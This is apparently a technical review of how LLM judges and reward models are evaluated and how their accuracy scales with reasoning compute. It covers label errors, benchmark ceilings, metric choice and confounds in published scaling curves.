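Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that consistently favour one system, so a ranking can also stop improving well before it is right. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems. It used Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The median was 0.667, so 6 of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. A majority vote of all five judges reached 0.778, below the 0.889 that each of the two best judges reached alone.

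Rank correlation is also easy to inflate. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more systems of varied quality raises the correlation, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. For a leaderboard, the experimenter should plot the correlation among systems of similar quality.

A judge's accuracy at ranking systems may be a poor guide to how well it will train a model. Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of one language model, each with a different reward model, and had people compare the results. The reward models' accuracy on individual human preferences best predicted which version people preferred, while rank correlation between systems had almost no predictive value. The evidence is limited because the study used only nine reward models and one training method, but the result makes sense because training uses individual verdicts.

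### How much is one point worth?

A one-point gain means something different at 50% accuracy than at 95%. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the last column below assumes that a correct response has to beat five wrong ones in a row:

| Change in accuracy | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds | Chance of winning five comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 51% | 2% | 0.04 | 3.1% → 3.5% |
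| 95% → 96% | 20% | 0.23 | 77.4% → 81.5% |

Plotting the error rate works well for a judge that is already accurate if each error has a consequence, such as a person having to correct it. A logarithmic axis is preferable. Even a perfect judge can have a measured error rate above zero if some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

Log-odds are better for comparing gains from different starting points, such as those of a weak and a strong judge. But they are undefined at accuracies of 0% and 100%, and they exaggerate small differences near those values. On 100 cases, going from 98% to 99% means getting one more case right, but it raises the log-odds by 0.70. Log-odds also suit pairwise accuracy better than best-of-N selection, because log-odds of zero correspond to 50% accuracy, which is the chance level for pairwise comparisons but not necessarily for selection.

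When a judge is used to rank systems, a one-point gain in accuracy can help more near 50% than near 95%. If q is the judge's accuracy, the useful signal is 2q − 1. Going from 51% to 52% doubles the signal from 0.02 to 0.04, so the experimenter needs only about a quarter as many questions to separate two systems. Going from 95% to 96% raises it only from 0.90 to 0.92.

The choice of scale also changes how similar the two Skywork-Critic judges look on RewardBench. The larger one scores 93.3%, which is 4 points higher than the smaller one, and makes over a third fewer errors. In log-odds, the gap is about 0.5, the same as between 50% and 63%.

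## When does the benchmark limit the curve?

A scaling curve can flatten because the judge has stopped improving, or because the benchmark can't register any further improvement. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 184 of 200 pairs with 1,000 thinking tokens, and again in 184 with 8,000. The flat line could have any of these causes:

- Easy cases. The judge hardly needs to think about the 184 pairs it gets right, so extra thinking has almost nothing to improve.
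- Wrong or disputed labels. In the other 16 pairs, the label names the worse response, or the two responses are equally good. A judge that assesses these pairs correctly loses points.
- A limit of the judge. The 16 labels are right, and the judge makes the same mistakes however long it thinks.

Each cause has a different remedy: harder cases, better labels or another judge. The causes can also combine, and the 92% accuracy doesn't show which ones are present.

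Easy cases are common in older benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave the same cases to 114 models, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial ones. On RewardBench, every generative model gave the same verdict on 523 of 2,652 cases, about a fifth, and most of these verdicts matched the label. On RewardBench 2, they all agreed on only 12 of 1,385 cases.

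### How random label errors flatten a curve

Let a be the judge's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that the two kinds of mistake are independent. If there are only two possible verdicts, the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With 5% wrong labels, a true rise in accuracy from 90% to 98% appears as a rise from 86% to 93.2%. A perfect judge would score 95%, which is the benchmark ceiling.

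The gain shrinks only from 8 points to 7.2, so random label errors barely change the slope of an accuracy curve. They do much more to a curve of error rates. Take an invented judge that halves its errors every time its budget doubles:

| Thinking tokens | True errors | Observed errors | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 19.4% | – |
| 2,000 | 8% | 12.2% | 37% |
| 4,000 | 4% | 8.6% | 30% |
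| 8,000 | 2% | 6.8% | 21% |
| 16,000 | 1% | 5.9% | 13% |

The judge improves by the same factor each time, but the observed curve levels off just above 5%.

An experimenter who knows e can reverse the formula to get the true accuracy, a = (observed − e)/(1 − 2e). The result is sensitive to the estimate of e. An observed accuracy of 93.2% implies a true accuracy of 98% if 5% of the labels are wrong, but 96% if 3% are.

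With four responses to choose from, as in RewardBench 2, a mistaken judge matches a wrong label only if it picks the same wrong response. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong responses, the second term becomes (1 − a)e/3. The ceiling is still 1 − e.

### Labels that a better judge contradicts

Label errors are often systematic. A persuasive but false response can mislead both the person or model that wrote the label and a judge that thinks only briefly. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong for this reason. The judge is right on 96% of the correctly labelled cases, whether its compute budget is small or large. On the mislabelled cases, it finds the truly better response 40% of the time with the small budget and 90% with the large one.

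The judge's true accuracy rises from 93.2% to 95.7%, but its observed accuracy falls from 94.2% to 91.7%. A reader would conclude that longer thinking made the judge less accurate.

Land and Bikel use this pattern to find wrong labels. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which the probability that a judge matches the label on a case is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(s(θ − b)).

Here θ is the judge's general ability, b is the difficulty of the case, s is how sharply the case separates strong judges from weak ones, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak judge matches the label with probability c, and an arbitrarily strong one matches it with probability d. The method fits the formula to each case twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models tend to contradict the label, and the method flags the case.

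It flagged 874 of 19,164 cases across seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 then read arguments from models on both sides and classed 81% of the flagged labels as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. These percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the models that contradicted the labels.

A flagged case can still have a correct label. The method also flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that independent experts had validated. On those six, weak models seem to guess at random while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. Someone has to check each flagged case, because the models' responses alone don't show whether the label is wrong or the strong judges all made the same mistake.

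### The labels of RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. JudgeBench uses pairs of responses to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. The table shows where the labels came from and the share that Land and Bikel flagged:

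| Category | Cases | Source of the label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2: Factuality | 475 | Two models agree | 10% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tests a constraint, with manual checks | 21% |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check of every case | 9% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric, with manual checks | 7% |
| Focus | 495 | Altered prompts produce the bad responses | 10% |
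| Ties | 102 | Manual | – |
| JudgeBench: Knowledge | 308 | Answer key of an existing exam set | 14% |
| Reasoning | 149 | Answer key of an existing benchmark | 5% |
| Maths | 90 | Answer key of an existing benchmark | 7% |
| Coding | 73 | Unit tests | 3% |

It is not always clear how much of a benchmark was checked. Malik and colleagues say they manually verified every safety case, but Land and Bikel, one of whom also worked on RewardBench 2, say roughly half were verified.

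Land and Bikel analysed 1,373 cases from RewardBench 2 and 241 from JudgeBench, and flagged about 10% and 9% of them, respectively. Overall, the labels were wrong or debatable in 81% of flagged cases and 3% of unflagged ones. If those rates hold for each benchmark, about a tenth of the labels in both are wrong or debatable. A perfect judge would then score roughly 90%, or slightly more if it agreed with the debatable labels.

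Many of the errors found in the flagged cases came from the rule that produced the label. For example, a response can satisfy a constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter, and still be the worse answer. Other errors came from the source data, and a new benchmark can repeat one of these across many variants. Some cases have no best answer. In one from RM-Bench, a related benchmark, the user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both responses are refusals that treat the question as one about violence.

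The highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper is 84.1, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that outputs a number for each response. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. Both scores predate the current generation of models but were already within about 6 to 10 points of the estimated ceiling.

The Skywork model also scored 98.4 on Focus. If four fifths of the flagged Focus labels are wrong or debatable, a judge that is always right would score only about 92. Land and Bikel found that, across the preference benchmarks, this model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers optimised it too closely for them. But several other evaluators score above 96 on Focus, so some of the flagged labels may be right, or these evaluators may recognise how the bad responses were made.

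Even the reported size of JudgeBench varies between papers. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes 350 pairs, the category sizes in the table add up to 620, and Land and Bikel started from 249. According to the review, GPT-4o did little better than chance on JudgeBench when the benchmark came out in 2024, and reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Judges therefore had plenty of room to improve on JudgeBench at first, but its ceiling matters more as they get better.

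Making a benchmark harder can lower its ceiling. Suppose 2% of the labels in a 10,000-case dataset are wrong, and its builders keep only the cases where current models disagree with the label. If the models disagree with 10% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones, 980 correct labels and 180 wrong ones remain, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 15.5%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this effect in image benchmarks. In one part of ImageNet-Hard, human annotators judged 41% of the labels wrong.

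The estimate of e also depends on who checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses, and flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs. Of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 as errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. In the same part of ImageNet-Hard, two model judges together missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

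### Effort in a study with consensus labels

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges were 96.4% accurate at low effort and 96.5% at medium, the default. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and ten reasoning models judged whether each answer was correct. Each model was tested with three prompts at two effort levels, making 60 judge designs. At each effort level, the judges gave 18,000 verdicts, of which 644 were wrong at low effort and 623 at medium.

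Judging the answers was much easier than answering the questions because every judge received the correct answer. The judge only had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, which may take very little thinking even if the question is hard.

The labels also limit the result. All 60 designs agreed on 429 cases, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. The researchers used the majority verdict as the label for both groups and labeled the remaining 47 ambiguous cases by hand.

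By definition, then, every judge is 100% accurate on the 429 unanimous cases, and average accuracy on the 124 near-unanimous cases is at least 90%. The study counts a misconception as correct if all the models share it, and counts a judge as wrong if it alone notices something the others missed. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra contradicted the majority 57 times on the near-unanimous cases, always by rejecting an answer that most judges accepted. It was probably too strict in many of these cases, but the labels can't show whether it was ever right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that the consensus labels weaken their findings about accuracy.

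Even so, the effort level can't have a large average effect on accuracy here, whatever the correct labels are. Changing it changed only 2.0% of the verdicts, and accuracy can't change by more than the share of verdicts that change, so the average effect is at most 2 percentage points in either direction.

More thinking had the most room to improve accuracy on the ambiguous cases, which make up 8% of the benchmark but account for 79% of the errors. On these cases, the judges were 64.5% accurate at low effort and 64.2% at medium. Between the two settings, 13.5% of the verdicts changed, but the improvements and the new errors almost cancelled out. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since a judge can return different verdicts for the same request.

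This is good evidence that low effort is enough for comparing an answer with a reference. Forty-seven cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect on difficult comparisons, and the study doesn't test judges that must work out the correct answer themselves.

### What do humans score, and what does guessing score?

An accuracy of 60% can be excellent or useless, depending on how well humans agree and how well a judge could do without reading the response. Rao and Callison-Burch report both kinds of reference where their data allow it. For the human one, they compare each rater with the rounded average of the other raters. The table shows exact accuracy on four of their sets:

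| Cases | Three LLM judges | Human raters | Without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 14.1–29.8% | 51.4% | – |
| Replies in casual dialogues | 57.8–60.6% | 72.6% | – |
| Answers to questions from a public forum | 65.0–71.6% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| Replies by AI assistants | 39.2–54.6% | – | 60.0% |

On the forum questions, a baseline that used only the answer's source (ChatGPT or a Reddit user) was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge differed significantly from it. So although the judges seem to be better than humans on these questions, their accuracy alone doesn't show whether they read the answers carefully or favoured one kind of author.

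The assistant replies come from HelpSteer2, where the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the same answer. A judge's accuracy on these replies could rise from 45% to 55% with more inference compute and still be below that baseline.

On the essays, the human figure shows that a score near 100% is unrealistic and that a curve levelling off at 30% hasn't reached the limit of the labels. But part of the gap comes from how the researchers made the labels. In 46.8% of the essay labels, the raters' average fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded it up. The LLM judges tended to score lower than the raters, so rounding up probably lowered their measured accuracy.

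Human agreement isn't an upper limit on a judge's score either, because averaging several raters removes some of their individual mistakes. Suppose four people label each case as right or wrong, and each is independently correct 80% of the time. One person will match the majority of the other three in 73.8% of cases, while a perfect judge would match it in 89.6%. So a judge can score above the human figure and still have a lot of room to improve. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the target for the raters also differs slightly from the label used for the judges, because it averages one fewer rating.

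### How the mix of cases changes the slope

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judges with reasoning on and off. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and both settings used the same sampling temperature and nearly the same prompt. With reasoning off, the judge still wrote a short explanation, so the comparison isolates the effect of long reasoning better than a comparison with a one-word verdict would.

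Reasoning helped most on maths and code, where it also needed the least extra compute. On safety and knowledge it helped little, and sometimes lowered accuracy. One maths pair depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because 49 contributes two factors of 7. Without reasoning, the judge chose the more detailed response, which had miscounted the factors in 49, but with reasoning it did the calculation and chose the other response. In an easy pair, one response attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge was right with or without reasoning.

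Averaged over the evaluation data, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% while using about six times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small neural network, RACER, to decide from the question and the two responses whether reasoning is worth the extra compute. In a test with two related Llama-based judges, using the reasoning judge for every case gave 79.9% accuracy with 4.1 times the compute of the other judge. Using RACER to choose between them gave 80.4% with 2.5 times the compute. The half-point gain is small, but it is consistent with reasoning being unnecessary in many cases and harmful in a few.

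The models were poor at making this choice themselves. When Zhang and colleagues asked each Qwen3 judge whether it needed to reason about a case, it answered yes more than 99% of the time.

Since the gains are concentrated in a few domains, the average slope depends on how many cases those domains supply. Take an invented judge that gains 12 points from reasoning on maths and code and loses 1 point on everything else. With the domain sizes that Zhang and colleagues list, its average gain would be:

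| Benchmark | Share of maths and code | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 48% | 5.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 26% | 2.4 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 10% | 0.3 points |

The judge is the same in every row. Someone who tested it only on RewardBench 2 would find a nearly flat curve and might turn reasoning off for a coding project, where it would help most.

The measured gain also depends on how a paper averages the domains. RewardBench has four categories, one of which combines maths and code. If each category counts equally, as in the experiments by Jayarao and colleagues, the gain falls from 5.2 points to 2.25 without any verdict changing.

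Papers also change the mix when they use only part of a benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties category of RewardBench 2 and reserves 100 cases from each of the other categories for developing its method. The remaining test set of 1,263 cases has only 83 on maths and 60 on precise instructions. Zhang and colleagues also leave out Ties and describe each case as a pair of responses. Guessing scores 50% on pairs but 25% when the judge chooses among all four responses. A paper should therefore plot a separate curve for each domain and list the number of cases, the weights and the chance level.

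### Finding the cause of a flat curve

An experimenter can start by counting the cases that the judge gets right at every compute budget. If these make up nearly the whole benchmark, the curve has little room to rise, and the experimenter needs harder cases to test whether more thinking helps.

The experimenter shouldn't build a harder set from the cases that this judge got wrong in its low-budget run. A judge that flips a coin would score 0% on those cases in the original run and about 50% in any new one, so the curve would rise even though the judge hadn't improved. It is safer to choose cases using other models' results or a separate run that doesn't appear on the curve. The experimenter should then check the labels of the chosen cases, because selecting failures also selects cases with wrong labels.

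People checking the labels should reassess the cases without seeing the label or the judge's verdict. They should include cases where the judge agreed with the label, because checking only the disagreements can never lower the judge's score. Suppose a judge agrees with 920 of 1,000 labels, and a check of the 80 disagreements finds 30 wrong labels. The judge's accuracy then appears to be 95%. If another 10 labels are wrong among the 920 agreements, its true accuracy is 94%.

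If the judge still makes the same errors on cases with confirmed labels, more thinking of the kind tested isn't correcting them. Running a second judge on those cases helps narrow down the reason. If it gets them right from the same prompt, the information was available and the first judge failed to use it. If several strong judges give the same wrong answer, the prompt may lack something the labelers knew, such as an unwritten scoring convention. The experimenter can add that information and rerun the test at every budget with the same corrected labels.

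## Why do curves for different judges disagree?

Two judges can produce different curves on the same benchmark for reasons that have little to do with compute. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models on the pairs in RewardBench, once judging directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.4% without the reasoning and 77.5% with it, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. Most of Llama's loss was on safety pairs, where its accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

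The two models still disagreed after training. Huang and colleagues trained each one on two preference datasets, either to give only a verdict or to write its reasoning first:

| Model | Training data | Verdict only | Reasoning first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2 | 54.6% | 74.8% | +20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | 77.0% | 79.7% | +2.7 |
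| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2 | 83.5% | 79.8% | −3.7 |

The 20-point gain is large mainly because training on HelpSteer2 without reasoning left Llama 14 points below its untrained score. The loss in the last row is doubtful because the paper lists the same five scores for a different training method, possibly by mistake. Even without that row, the apparent value of reasoning depends heavily on the base model and the training data.

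### Prompts, formats and settings

A better prompt can raise accuracy with almost no extra compute. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) reports that adding task-specific criteria to GPT-5.4's prompt gained 3.0 points at negligible cost, while combining several scores gained 9.8 points at five times the cost. If one paper includes such criteria and another doesn't, their curves for the same model could start 3 points apart.

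A prompt can also suit one budget better than another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests whether judges notice omissions in AI-written clinical notes. An automatic optimiser developed one of the paper's prompts while the judge ran without reasoning. Running the same prompt at high effort raised the judge's score on 151 held-out pairs from 0.546 to 0.669, with a 95% interval for the gain from 0.059 to 0.189. This is good evidence that effort helped with that prompt, but an optimiser that tested its prompts at high effort might have chosen a different one. The gap between the best judges at each budget could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.123.

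The verdict format can make a judge reason even when thinking is off. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) required the judge to fill in a reasoning field before the verdict field. In all 279 responses, the judge assigned a probability of at least 0.99998 to the verdict it wrote, which suggests that the verdict was already settled in the reasoning field. A paper that counts only thinking tokens will plot such a judge at zero, while another paper's zero point may come from a judge that writes its verdict first.

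Some experiments change several of these things at once. Laddha and colleagues changed both the prompt and the verdict format between their 10-token and 8,192-token settings. For models with a thinking mode, they also turned it on and raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.6. They report that models that always think need sampling to work properly, but the models that can answer directly could have used a temperature of 0.6 in both settings.

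Tokens also aren't quite the same unit for different judges, because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose the same trace takes 4,000 tokens with one judge's tokenizer and 5,000 with another's. A cap of 4,000 tokens lets the first judge finish but cuts off the last fifth of the second judge's reasoning. Plotting accuracy against FLOPs or money avoids treating the two kinds of token as equal, but it doesn't undo the effect of the cap.

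Equal settings don't produce equal amounts of thinking. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a median of 639 thinking tokens with a budget of 8,000. The paper reports that a budget of that size can also produce a median below ten. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) sets judges from three companies to "high", which is sensible for a panel but doesn't equalize their compute.

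Closed judges can also change without notice, as DeepSeek's service seems to have done during the study by Rao and Callison-Burch. *Late but Valuable* (2026), which studies the value of reasoning under deadlines, collected its medium-effort responses about 13 hours after its low-effort ones and reports the gap next to the result. Few papers date their runs so precisely, and without those dates readers can't tell whether a provider might have updated the model between two points on a curve.

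### RM-R1 trains a new judge for each budget

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that a judge's performance clearly improves as its inference budget rises from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They tested five budgets with a judge built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and averaged the results over three reward-model benchmarks, RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

They also applied each limit during training, so the judge tested at 512 tokens had trained with a 512-token limit, and the judge tested at 8,192 tokens had trained with an 8,192-token limit. The training data and other settings were the same. The plot therefore shows five different judges, each at one budget.

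They matched the limits to make the comparison fair, which is reasonable because training with a limit of 8,192 tokens gives a judge little incentive to be brief. A 512-token limit would often cut such a judge off before it had compared the responses. A judge trained under the shorter limit has had a chance to learn to finish in time, because its reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for anything else, including no verdict.

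Besides brevity, the training limit can affect how much a judge learns. The algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same case, so if the limit cuts off every attempt before the verdict, they all earn −1 and the judge learns nothing from that case. A judge with a higher limit can also write up to 16 times as much per attempt, so its training may use more compute on the same data.

The following invented accuracies show how far the designs can diverge:

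| | Run at 512 tokens | Run at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 512 tokens | 76% | 78% |
| Trained at 8,192 tokens | 64% | 86% |

With matched limits, the gain is 10 points, from 76% to 86%. If A(t, b) is the accuracy of a judge trained at limit t and run at limit b, this gain has two parts:

A(8,192, 8,192) − A(512, 512) = [A(8,192, 8,192) − A(8,192, 512)] + [A(8,192, 512) − A(512, 512)] = 22 − 12.

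The judge trained at 8,192 tokens gains 22 points from the larger inference budget, but 12 of those points only make up for what it loses at 512 tokens because it wasn't trained at that length. Raising the limit of the judge trained at 512 tokens would add only 2 points.

RM-R1's experiment helps a developer choose a limit before training a judge. It doesn't show how changing the limit would affect an existing judge. Chen and colleagues could test this by running each of their five judges at all five limits, which would take 20 more evaluation runs and no new training.

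The truncation curves in *Reward Reasoning Model* look similar to RM-R1's but measure something different. Its judges were also trained from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with the same rewards, but each had a maximum response length of 8,192 tokens throughout training. Its curves therefore correspond to the bottom row of the table, while RM-R1's correspond to the diagonal. The difference in training limits could fully explain any difference between the two papers' slopes.

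### J1-7B and the effect of reinforcement learning

Chan, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict both of these papers. In *J1: Exploring Simple Test-Time Scaling for LLM-as-a-Judge*, they report that existing judges don't inherently improve with simple test-time scaling, which here means inserting "wait" when the judge tries to stop thinking. Their judge, J1-7B, is a different model from the J1 judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained at Meta.

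J1-7B was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate traces that contained a lot of reflection, but afterwards its accuracy still rose only weakly with more inference compute. A clear upward trend appeared mainly in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts. By the paper's measure, the final judge's scaling trend was 5.1% stronger than that of earlier judges.

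These results are compatible with the rising curve in *Reward Reasoning Model*, because that experiment cut traces short, whereas inserting "wait" extends them. Wu found the same contrast on maths problems.

Reinforcement learning plausibly makes extensions more useful. A model that imitates reflective traces may learn to write "wait" without learning to find mistakes, while a reward for correct verdicts favours reflection that corrects wrong ones. But the two stages used different data. According to the model card, *J1-7B-RL*, the imitation data came from HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuard and Magpie, and the reinforcement learning used the English part of a dataset called RISE. The judge with the steeper curve therefore had more training and was trained on new cases. Training a judge by imitation on the RISE cases and then running the same scaling test would help separate the effect of the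 method from that of the data.

The card's scores without any mention of scaling show how much else changed:

| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.01 | 86.91 |
| RewardMath | 82.40 | 90.15 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 53.88 | 59.05 |
| CodePrefBench | 49.20 | 67.80 |
| Average | 67.62 | 75.98 |

More than half of the average gain comes from CodePrefBench. After the imitation stage, the judge scored close to chance on that benchmark, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from the same family, scored 67.59. Some of the steeper trend could come from the judge becoming competent at code, since rechecking an answer helps little if the judge can't assess it at all.

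The card's example code also changes more than the amount of thinking. The standard version gives the judge detailed instructions, but the version with "wait" gives it only the question and the two answers. The code also inserts "wait" after at most 1,024 tokens, even if the judge hasn't finished its first analysis, so some insertions would only give it more tokens to finish. The card is marked as unfinished, and the paper's experiments may have used different code. Anyone who builds a curve from these examples should use the same prompt throughout and record which traces had ended on their own.

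### The same recipe at different stages

Two checkpoints from one training run can have different curves. The 7-billion-parameter judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* improved steadily in every RewardBench category throughout training. Trace length can also change during training. Chen and colleagues found that responses grew steadily longer when reinforcement learning started from an ordinary model, but became shorter and then longer again when the model had first learned from reasoning traces. More training can therefore make a judge more accurate while moving its natural stopping point in either direction.

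Huang and colleagues found that shorter training traces worked better for their Llama judge. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained a long analysis followed by a brief explanation. After online reinforcement learning, the judge scored 84.1% if it had first been trained on the explanations alone, and 78.7% if it had been trained on the full traces. This is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show that either judge would improve with shorter thinking at inference.

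### DirectJudge: the same data without reasoning

*Reward Reasoning Model* keeps more of the recipe fixed when it compares its reasoning judges with DirectJudge, its name for the judges that learn to give a verdict immediately. Both kinds share their base models as well as their training data. Their accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Category | Direct, 7B | Reasoning, 7B | Direct, 32B | Reasoning, 32B |
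|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The reasoning judges lead overall because of their scores in the reasoning category. On average across the other three categories, the direct judges lead by 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 32 billion. A developer who wants a judge for ordinary conversations might reasonably choose a direct judge, which also uses far less inference compute.

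It's harder to say on which kinds of conversation reasoning makes judges less accurate. The smaller reasoning judge is 4.8 points behind on safety and slightly ahead on difficult chat, while the larger one is 4.0 points behind on difficult chat and slightly ahead on safety. The two judges differ in training as well as size. The larger one, with 32 billion parameters, was trained at half the learning rate, and its data included synthetic pairs from questions with checkable answers, which the smaller judge's data left out.

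This design compares two kinds of training a developer could choose, using the same base model and preference pairs. It doesn't isolate the effect of thinking tokens, because the two judges have different weights. Their training compute probably differs a lot too, since the reasoning judge made 16 attempts at each pair during training, with up to 8,192 tokens per attempt, while a direct verdict takes only a few tokens. The base models had already learned to reason at length, which may put the direct judge at a disadvantage compared with one built from an ordinary model.

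Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. With the full training data, a judge trained only on the correct verdicts averaged 77.4% over their three benchmarks, and RM-R1 averaged 81.2%. Because RM-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, they added a comparison in which both judges learned only by imitation, from about 9,000 examples. The direct judge then averaged 76.6% and the reasoning judge 79.2%. The gap was 0.2 points on RewardBench and 5.1 points on RMB.

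The imitation-only comparison removes only one difference between the judges. Stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the reasoning traces, so the reasoning judge still learned from their analysis as well as from the labels. It's probably impossible to give both judges exactly the same training, because learning to reason requires traces or rewards that a direct judge has no use for.

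### Do larger judges gain more from reasoning?

Chen and colleagues found that larger judges gained more from reasoning training, while Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges gained less from turning reasoning on. These findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues measured the relative improvement in models from before to after training, while Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same trained model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to larger judges already being more accurate without reasoning, which leaves less room to improve.

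The effect of size also depends on the base model. The next table gives RM-R1's average over its three benchmarks:

| Base model | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Instruct | 73.9% | 77.8% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.2% | 79.6% | 81.5% |

Increasing the judge's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 3.9 points with one base model and 10.4 with the other. The training recipes also differed, because the DeepSeek models had already learned from about 800,000 examples and went straight to reinforcement learning. A paper that tested only one base model could report a modest or a large benefit from size, depending on which one it used.

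### Which comparisons keep the judge the same?

The simplest controlled comparison uses one checkpoint with thinking on and off, as Zhang and colleagues and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* did with Qwen3. The weights stay fixed, so a difference in accuracy can't come from training one judge more than another. But the model may have been trained better for one mode than for the other.

Running one checkpoint at several budgets shows the shape of that judge's curve. This is the best design for someone who has already chosen a judge and wants to set its budget. The result may not apply to other judges, and a low cap may cut off the output of a judge whose training never rewarded brevity.

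An experimenter needs a separate curve for each of several checkpoints, all on the same cases, to find out whether a pattern is general. Wang and colleagues did this in OSWorld-Pro with three GPT-5.6 models at six effort levels. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used six judges, from two model families at three effort levels, to grade the same answers. Each judge's average score was within 0.012 of the panel's. This is strong evidence that effort barely changed how generous the judges were, but average scores can stay the same while individual verdicts become more or less accurate.

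Testing judges at only one budget can produce a misleading ranking. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested several models at different token budgets, though not as judges, and found that their curves crossed. The best model at a small budget may therefore not be the best at a large one.

Changing the model and the effort together makes it even harder to learn about the effect of compute. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared GPT-5.3 at high effort with GPT-5.5 without reasoning on 100 human-labeled pairs. The researchers chose GPT-5.5 because it agreed better with the labels that mattered most to their study. That is a reasonable way to choose between two available judges, but the comparison can't show whether reasoning would have helped GPT-5.5 or whether GPT-5.3 needed it.

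Grayzel concludes that reasoning effort is a "model-specific lever", with a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B and almost none on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may well be right, and in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff the choice of model also mattered more than the effort level. But Grayzel tested the two judges on different samples of proofs and over different ranges of effort, from minimal to xhigh for GPT-OSS and only from the default to high for Gemini. GPT-OSS's accuracy might also barely change between medium and high, and Gemini might be less accurate at settings below its default. Running both judges at every available effort level on the same proofs would show whether the difference comes from the models.

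### The main published curves

The table includes comparisons with only two points because papers often cite them as evidence of scaling. "None described" means the paper describes no other change between the points, though a provider could still have changed a closed model.

| Judge | Control | Unit | Metric | Benchmark | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 7B, 14B and 32B | Cutting off the trace | Token limit | Accuracy | RewardBench | None described within a curve; training data between 7B and 32B |
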